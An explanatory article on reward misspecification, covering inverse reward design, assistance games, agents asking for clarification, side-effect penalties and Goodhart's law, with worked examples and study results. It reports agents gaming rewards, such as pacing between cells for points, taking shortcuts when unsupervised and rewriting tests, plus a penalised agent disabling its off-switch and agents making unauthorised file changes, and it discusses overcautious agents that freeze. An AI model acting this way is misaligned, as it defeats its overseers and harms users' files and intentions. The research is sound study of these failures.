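For example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One takes 6 steps on dirt, and the other takes 4 steps but crosses 2 cells of grass. Each step reduces the reward by 1. Alice could write a proxy that leads to either route, and she writes one that leads to the dirt route. The robot starts out considering it equally likely that grass doesn't matter and that each cell of grass reduces the reward by another 3. If grass doesn't matter, the total reward is −6 for the dirt route and −4 for the grass route, so with β at 1 Alice would have chosen the dirt route only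 12 percent of the time. If grass does matter, the totals are −6 and −10, and she would have chosen the dirt route 98 percent of the time. Her choice therefore raises the robot's probability that grass matters from 50 to 89 percent.

Suppose the robot also considers weights of 0 and −10 for lava. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect w·φ̃ or Z(w). Alice's choice is therefore equally likely under either weight, and the robot has no reason to change how likely it thinks each one is. This is true even if her proxy explicitly gives lava a weight of 0, because any other number would have worked just as well in training.

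In use, the robot finds a shortcut that crosses one cell of lava and saves 2.

| Method of planning | Shortcut compared with going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy literally | 0 + 2 = 2 | Shortcut |
| Average the two weights | −5 + 2 = −3 | Go round |
| Assume the worse weight | −10 + 2 = −8 | Go round |

Averaging is only as safe as the prior. If the robot had given the −10 weight a probability of 10 percent, the average would be −1 + 2 = 1, and it would take the shortcut despite a one in ten chance of disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. The robot draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior, then chooses the route

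ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)],

which is the route whose lowest reward under any of the sampled weights is highest. They found it more robust to take the minimum separately at each step. Otherwise a single sampled set of weights has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain one.

The worst case also needs a reference point that counts as 0, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what Alice wants but can change which option looks worst. In the table, the reference point is going round. If it is staying at the start instead, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. The best reference point in early tests was the average behaviour on the training map, which leads an uncertain robot to stick to the kind of terrain it crossed in training.

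### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable reward weight for it. A second version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that Alice's reward would have worked equally well in training with its weights on the other sensor, so it goes to a cell that both sensors read as a target.

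The other two versions were harder because the robot had no lava detector. It observed each cell as 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward to the raw numbers using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

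Inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in the two simple versions and did about as well with the raw numbers. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method because it assigned each lava cell to a familiar category, sometimes "target", before the robot could judge it. This hid the evidence that the cell was new.

### Too few hypotheses, or too much caution

The robot can guard only against objectives it considers. If the only values it considers for lava are 0 and −1, the worst case for the shortcut is −1 + 2 = 1, so it drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of three colours comes close to what Alice wants, so the true objective is not among the robot's hypotheses and inference cannot find it.

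A robot that considers many hypotheses and plans for the worst has the opposite problem. It avoids a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, because it has seen neither before. A delivery robot like this might refuse to cross a new doormat. Ruling out the more alarming hypotheses would make the robot useful again, but one of them might be true.

The method also treats Alice's mistakes as random, although real designers may keep forgetting the same kind of thing. And it must solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in complicated environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using what the robot had inferred.

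### Asking the designer, and designing one environment at a time

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions that ask the designer to compare rewards. In its example, Alice is training an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop one, but she doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. The assistant can infer from her final reward only that the $7 flight was best, so it offers her two deliberately imperfect rewards. One would buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the assistant learns that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight.

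The assistant chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what Alice wanted. The subtraction rules out questions Alice would answer almost at random, such as which of two nearly identical backflips is better.

With a simulated designer, as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. But Alice compares the rewards by the behavior they produce in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, her answers can't show how she values lava, so someone has to build a map that includes it.

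Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, addressed a different difficulty. A designer who adjusts one reward to suit several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. They let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treated each as independent evidence:

P(θ | all the rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(reward 1 | θ, environment 1) × P(reward 2 | θ, environment 2) × …,

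where θ stands for the true weights. A reward written for a room with a vase and no people is evidence about vases. A reward for a room with a person and no vase is evidence about how far to stay from people. Multiplying the terms combines the two, and the robot then plans with the average of the resulting weights.

The researchers tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm working near a person and a vase. On average, designing separately took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in new environments. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all the relevant features, because each separate problem was then as complicated as the whole. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the reduction in time was no longer significant. The participants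 also had an easier job than real designers, because the researchers showed them the behaviour to aim for.

### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, the person writes a reward and the system interprets it. In an assistance game, the system keeps learning about the goal while it works with the person. Both act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows the goal, θ. The aim is still to maximise the expected total reward, but the reward at each step now depends on θ and on both their actions. The system starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

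Here, the assistant should gain nothing by hiding a mess, because its reward depends on whether the room is clean, not on a rating. It also has a reason to ask questions, because it has to learn the goal before it can serve it.

The two main objections are that planning under this kind of uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, and that the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates the second objection with a person who is building one of two Tetris shapes and can place the next block at the side or on top. Suppose the assistant believes that people who want the first shape start at the side 90 percent of the time, and that people who want the second do so 30 percent of the time. Seeing a block placed at the side then raises its confidence in the first shape from 50 to 75 percent. If people who want the second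 shape actually start at the side just as often as those who want the first, the assistant should have stayed at 50 percent.

Early work avoided both problems by using tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

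A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from planning. One part of their system predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and another uses those predictions to search through possible actions. They modelled the person by combining planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Models that simply maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly.

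In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

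This is good evidence that the computation is manageable in a fairly complex world. It is weaker evidence about avoiding bad proxies, because the researchers had the plan of every house and could calculate the true reward exactly. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, while another model that can read the task judges the result. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user. But the judge would still be a proxy, and the assistant might learn to fool it instead.

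### A request states only part of what the user wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A request to an AI agent needs the same kind of interpretation. A user who asks for a faster website without mentioning the photographs has not given permission to delete them.

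In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) argue that a user's request is a proxy and the user's intent is the true reward. An agent told to maximise test coverage can write tests that run every line of a program and check nothing. An agent told to make code fast can make it impossible to maintain. The analogy is loose, because the agent isn't necessarily maximising anything while it follows the request, but the request, like a proxy reward, leaves out part of what the person wants.

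How much that information matters depends on what is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. They ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

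Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mainly made the agents use more computation. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but reduced the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. An agent could therefore finish the job and appear successful while breaking a rule the user cared about.

The size of that last figure partly reflects the test's design. The researchers deliberately gave the agents tools whose use broke a rule, and in some versions nobody had stated that rule. But real workplaces also contain passwords and private files that an agent can open but shouldn't.

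### Whether and when agents ask

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes three responses to a vague request: the agent can ask, state an assumption and continue, or show no sign of noticing the vagueness. Stating the assumption at least lets the user correct it. The third response is common enough to be a problem. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that coding agents struggled to tell vague requests from complete ones. Their performance improved by up to 74 percent when they interacted with the user about vague requests.

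Training can help an agent learn when to ask for clarification. Given a mix of vague and complete instructions, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95 percent of all cases. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would catch every vague instruction but would also annoy users with needless questions about complete ones.

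The agent also has to ask in time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from requests and supplied it at fixed points in the work. The table gives the share of tasks on one benchmark that agents completed at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which file to use |
|---|---|---|
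| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A goal shapes nearly everything an agent does, so an agent that learns it late has to start again. An agent can often find a missing input by looking around, so information about inputs stays somewhat useful for longer. Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

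In 300 sessions, the agents decided for themselves when to ask the user questions, and they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume so. Ordinary agents in that study generally asked fewer questions when their reasoning effort was increased. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to work out what the user meant.

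### What a question is worth

Questions take up the user's time, and asking more of them doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 incomplete programming tasks and found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

As with the delivery robot's choice of routes, an answer is worth the amount it adds to the result on average. If the robot asks Alice about the lava, there is a 50 percent chance that she will say it is harmless and the robot will gain 2 from the shortcut, so the answer is worth 1. The robot should ask when the question would burden Alice by less than 1.

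Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this calculation into a language-model agent, as a form of assistance game that needs no extra training. The agent lists several things the user might mean and weights each one. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how well it could act afterwards, and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

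An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting first. If the user can easily correct a draft, writing one and waiting for comments may work better than asking questions. In tests where users could correct its answers, this agent asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods needed more. This wouldn't work for mistakes that can't be corrected, such as deleting a file or driving a robot into lava.

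In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users, so we don't yet know how well the method works with real people, who may be impatient or unsure what they want.

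The calculation also can't account for rules the agent hasn't considered, a weakness it shares with inverse reward design. An agent that doesn't imagine a rule against opening a private file will see no value in asking about it. Huang and colleagues found signs of this when they estimated the effect of users answering the questions that agents actually asked. The answers would let agents complete much of the unfinished work but would prevent few of the constraint violations. An unclear goal often stops an agent, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent can finish a task without discovering that a constraint is missing.

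## Penalising damage to things the objective does not mention

An agent can't ask about a rule it has never considered, and a designer's reward function is poor evidence about things that were absent when they wrote it. A side-effect penalty is a more general safeguard because it lowers the agent's reward whenever it changes the world more than the task needs. The designer then doesn't have to list each thing to protect, such as a vase, a socket or a wall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, hard optimisation without some such restraint drives every attribute the objective omits to its minimum.

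Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

The first term is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. In the second term, d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose a baseline and a measure of change.

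The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

### Three measures of change

A simple penalty applies when the agent can no longer return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so it is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that the penalty gives it no reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

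Relative reachability instead measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max[R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0].

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. If the best route takes N steps, R is γᵣ to the power N, where the discount factor γᵣ is at most 1. When γᵣ is 1, R is the chance of ever reaching x, so changes that the agent can undo add no penalty. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, which increases the penalty.

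Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019), measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect by taking action a and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. Its reward for the real task becomes

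R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step and λ is the weight. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 7 if the agent waits, and 4, 8 and 8 if it breaks a vase. The changes add up to 7, and dividing by 25 gives 0.28. At a λ of 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.19, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal.

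Turner and colleagues argue that random goals can protect things people care about, because the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer should have written. In their small test worlds, five random goals were enough to provide this protection.

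Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replaced the penalty with a bonus for staying able to do whatever task comes next. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. In each state the agent receives

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ].

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If γ is 0.99, a future task that takes 10 steps has a value of 0.90, and an impossible one has a value of 0.

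This basic version also rewards the agent for stopping other people from using things up. To remove this incentive, a revised version adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the inaction baseline and needs N′ steps to complete the task. The value becomes E[γ^max(N, N′)], so the slower of the two agents determines the bonus. If a task would have become impossible anyway, the agent gains nothing by keeping it possible. In a world without chance events, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

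### A vase on the short path

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the left side of a three-by-three grid, the goal is in the middle of the right side, and a vase stands in the centre. Going through the vase takes 2 steps and going round it takes 4. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 50, so without a penalty the agent gets 48 by breaking the vase and 46 by going round it.

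The agent can be in any of 8 cells while the vase is intact and any of 9 once it is broken, which makes 17 states. After breaking the vase, the agent can never return to the 8 states in which it was intact. With γᵣ at 1, and treating the goal as a cell the agent can leave, relative reachability gives d = 8 ÷ 17, or 0.47, for breaking the vase and 0 for going round it. The table uses the stepwise baseline, which penalises the breakage once.

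| Penalty weight β | Through the vase | Round the vase | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 46 | Through |
| 2 | 47.1 | 46 | Through |
| 4 | 46.1 | 46 | Through |
| 5 | 45.6 | 46 | Round |
| 10 | 43.3 | 46 | Round |

With the stepwise penalty, the agent goes around the vase once β exceeds 4.25, because the penalty for breaking it, 0.47β, is then greater than the 2 it saves by taking the shorter route. With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalised again on its last step because the vase is still broken, so it changes route at a β of about 2.1. A longer detour needs a larger β. If going around took 10 extra steps, the stepwise penalty would protect the vase only when β was above 21.25.

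The penalty also has to let the agent break things when the task requires it. If the reward of 50 is for a coin inside the vase, one step away, breaking the vase earns 49 − 0.47β. The agent therefore breaks it when the weight β is below about 104 and stands still when β is higher. A weight of 10 or 50 gives the right behaviour in both cases.

In Krakovna and colleagues' similar grid, an ordinary agent broke the vase in every attempt, while agents with an exactly calculated future-task bonus never did. Agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network averaged 0.12 breakages per attempt. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state also protected the vase, but it failed in a world where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Every route there was irreversible, so the agent lost the bonus whatever it did and took the quickest route, which wedged the box in a corner. With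 the exact future-task bonus, the agent pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved.

### What each baseline gets wrong

In one of the 2018 test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating sushi is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the plate off the belt, although this didn't help them reach their own goal. This behaviour is called interference. In the 2020 paper, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy of doing nothing. Both inaction baselines avoid the problem here, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

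The inaction baseline has a different fault, which is that it can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another test environment, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would soon have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every later step. To avoid that penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The stepwise baseline prevents this offsetting by penalising each change only once, when the agent makes it.

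But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline already includes the fall by the time the vase lands, so the breakage goes unpenalised. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, with and without its latest action, and compare the results. This needs a good model of the world, and it still isn't enough. Suppose the agent has to open a door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The comparison penalises opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome and the agent has no reason to prevent it.

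| Baseline | Interferes with the sushi | Puts the vase back on the belt | Leaves the door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Yes |

This is why Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018 and, in 2020, the baseline of inaction since the start. Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both cancel an earlier action, but the user wants only the door closed, and neither baseline distinguishes the two. The 2020 experiments didn't test for offsetting. The future-task bonus probably has the same problem, since it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

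Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline would compare the agent's action with that crash, so it would not penalise an agent for spilling coffee in the car while driving.

### Too much caution, and changes the user wants

If the penalty's weight, λ, is too high, the agent may do nothing. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, reaching the goal ends the attempt, which reduces the value of every auxiliary goal to 0. The penalty fraction is then 1, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes.

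A designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent completes its task. The 2020 experiments similarly used the highest β that still let the agent earn its task reward. In 2018, the researchers instead chose the β that gave the best results on the true objective, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do.

Even when their weight is well chosen, these penalties measure change regardless of whether anyone wants it. A building robot receives the same penalty for knocking down a wall the owner wants gone as for knocking down the wrong wall. The task reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty, and no reward offsets the penalty for improvements that the task reward leaves out.

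Relative reachability at least penalises only lost options, so the agent can create new ones freely. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, because an agent that expects to be switched off keeps more options open by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In *Conservative Agency*, the version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full method with the stepwise baseline and simulation left it alone. The full method also passed the other four tests, which covered a crate, a bystander, offsetting and interference. The 2018 paper suggests weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning those weights from human feedback. That could reduce the penalty for wanted changes, but the designer would again depend on people to identify what matters.

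### Larger worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured damage to green cells, which did not affect the reward. They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a small neural network trained on what the agent saw while moving at random.

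On the four tasks, the agent's side-effect scores were 28, 39, 63 and about 75 percent of an ordinary agent's. It matched or beat the ordinary agent's reward on three tasks and earned less on the one where its side-effect score was 63 percent. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

They also tried penalising every cell that differed from the starting state. On two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, this caused less damage than attainable utility preservation, but the agent earned less reward. On the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. A starting-state baseline therefore worked poorly in a large changing world, as it had with the sushi.

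Computation is another limit. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes. The neural-network version could run on the puzzle but still caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an ordinary agent. Since these penalties shape the policy that training produces, the agent can still do serious damage while it is learning.

### Side effects in current agents

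Agents that work on computers cause side effects fairly often. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a 2026 benchmark of 201 office tasks, recorded unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs by 11 leading models. They also occurred in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only whether the goal was achieved would have missed them. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate was still 8.4 percent on unambiguous tasks designed to make such mistakes likely.

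*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed or leaked files. Agents overwrote or otherwise altered files in 44 percent of these cases and deleted files in 39 percent, and 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) includes 18 reported failures in which an agent removed or damaged a working feature while doing something else. These collections show what kinds of damage happen but not how often, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

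The new benchmarks also define a side effect differently. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended if the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have finished the task without causing it, it breaks a normal expectation, and it comes from a plausible misreading or overreach. For example, a task may require making a script executable, but it generally doesn't require letting every user of the machine edit it. This standard allows the changes a user wants, which a reachability penalty can't do by itself, but someone has to decide what each task permits.

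### Language models in the safety gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test worlds from 2017, into text. In five of them, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that reflects what the designer wants. In the other four, which test robustness, the two rewards are the same. One of the five, Sokoban, tests for side effects. The agent has to move a box to reach its goal and can leave the box somewhere it can't be recovered.

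The researchers ran four models without further training, for 100 attempts in each world, with up to 50 moves per attempt. The prompt gave the map, the agent's symbol, the possible moves and the last four steps. It didn't mention the goal, the reward or anything to avoid. The table gives average observed and hidden rewards.

| World | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Approximate hidden maximum |
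|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 | 45 |
| Absent Supervisor (a shortcut that costs points only under supervision) | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 40 |
| Boat Race (arrows that give points on a circuit) | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 45 |
| Tomato Watering (a bucket that makes dry plants look watered) | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 15 |
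| Safe Interruptibility (a tile that may shut the agent down) | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 | 40 |

In Sokoban, every model's hidden reward was between 6.4 and 9.5 points below its observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao don't consider this a large gap, but it was consistent. For three of the models, one batch of attempts had a gap of exactly 10 points and the same spread in both rewards, which suggests the model did the same damage every time. Nobody had told the models that the box mattered, so the result shows what they do by default, not whether they would obey an instruction.

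Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on Safe Interruptibility by accident, because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it. In Boat Race, the same model completed laps, while GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect points. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without that instruction. All four models nearly solved two of the robustness worlds, did fairly well on a third, and scored below zero when the position of the lava changed.

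Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds. Each model makes several attempts at once, and training reinforces those that score better than the rest. In Boat Race, the two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. However, the researchers stopped that model's runs in both worlds early to save money. The models found the shortcut so quickly that they never tried the safe route, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their history and rewarding randomness did not fix this.

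Training worked in the moving-lava world, where the reward was correct. In Island Navigation, most of the models learned to walk into the water, because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering around.

Sokoban wasn't one of the four training worlds, and Çağatan and Zhao didn't test a side-effect penalty. No published study appears to have trained a current language-model agent with relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or the future-task bonus. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to choose among a language-model agent's candidate actions, but they didn't train the agent with it. Exact relative reachability can't be calculated when the environment is a computer, because a thousand on-off settings alone allow about 10³⁰¹ states. Attainable utility preservation needs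 only a few auxiliary goals, so it seems the most likely of the three to work at that scale, but the best evidence for using it in training still comes from SafeLife.

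## Limiting how hard the system optimises the proxy

Developers can also limit how far training pushes the policy towards a high score, which, unlike adding a side-effect penalty, leaves the objective unchanged. For example, stopping the content recommender's optimisation halfway would have kept the gain without requiring a better proxy.

### Why heavy optimisation breaks a proxy

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the examples about long answers come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

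| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example | Does weaker optimisation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high score is partly luck | Picking basketball players by height alone | Hardly, since it also reduces the gain |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a point, and the policy goes far past it | Yes, a great deal |
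| Causal | The proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy pads its answers | Only by limiting the waste |
| Adversarial | An agent manipulates the proxy | A coding agent rewrites the tests | Only while the agent can't find the trick |

Regressional Goodhart makes the true gain smaller than the gain in score but doesn't reverse it. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points better on average, and one that scores 6 points above average is 3 points better. More generally, Gao and colleagues show that the average true gain is the gain in score times Var(true value) ÷ [Var(true value) + Var(noise)], so the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice.

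This depends on large errors being rare enough. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader is exactly right except in one case in a million, when it adds 10 points. An answer that scores 5 is almost certainly worth about 5. But an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly one worth about 0 to which the grader mistakenly gave 10 extra points, because true values of 10 are far rarer than one in a million. Raising the score from 5 to 10 therefore lowers the expected true value from about 5 to about 0.

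El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a shift from the weak to the strong form as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, so the relationship between them also matters.

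### Over-optimising a reward model

Measuring this effect with human judges would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", whose scores stood for the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

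One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the policy away from its starting point by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, follows

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score stops rising when a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For example, suppose that a is 1.2 and b is 0.3. These values are illustrative.

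| Answers to choose from, n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from six answers gives three quarters of the largest possible gain, and choosing from 22,000 is no better. The proxy score keeps rising down the table. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The last row uses far more answers than they tested.

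For reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(a − b ln d), which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the gold score declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters benefited less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

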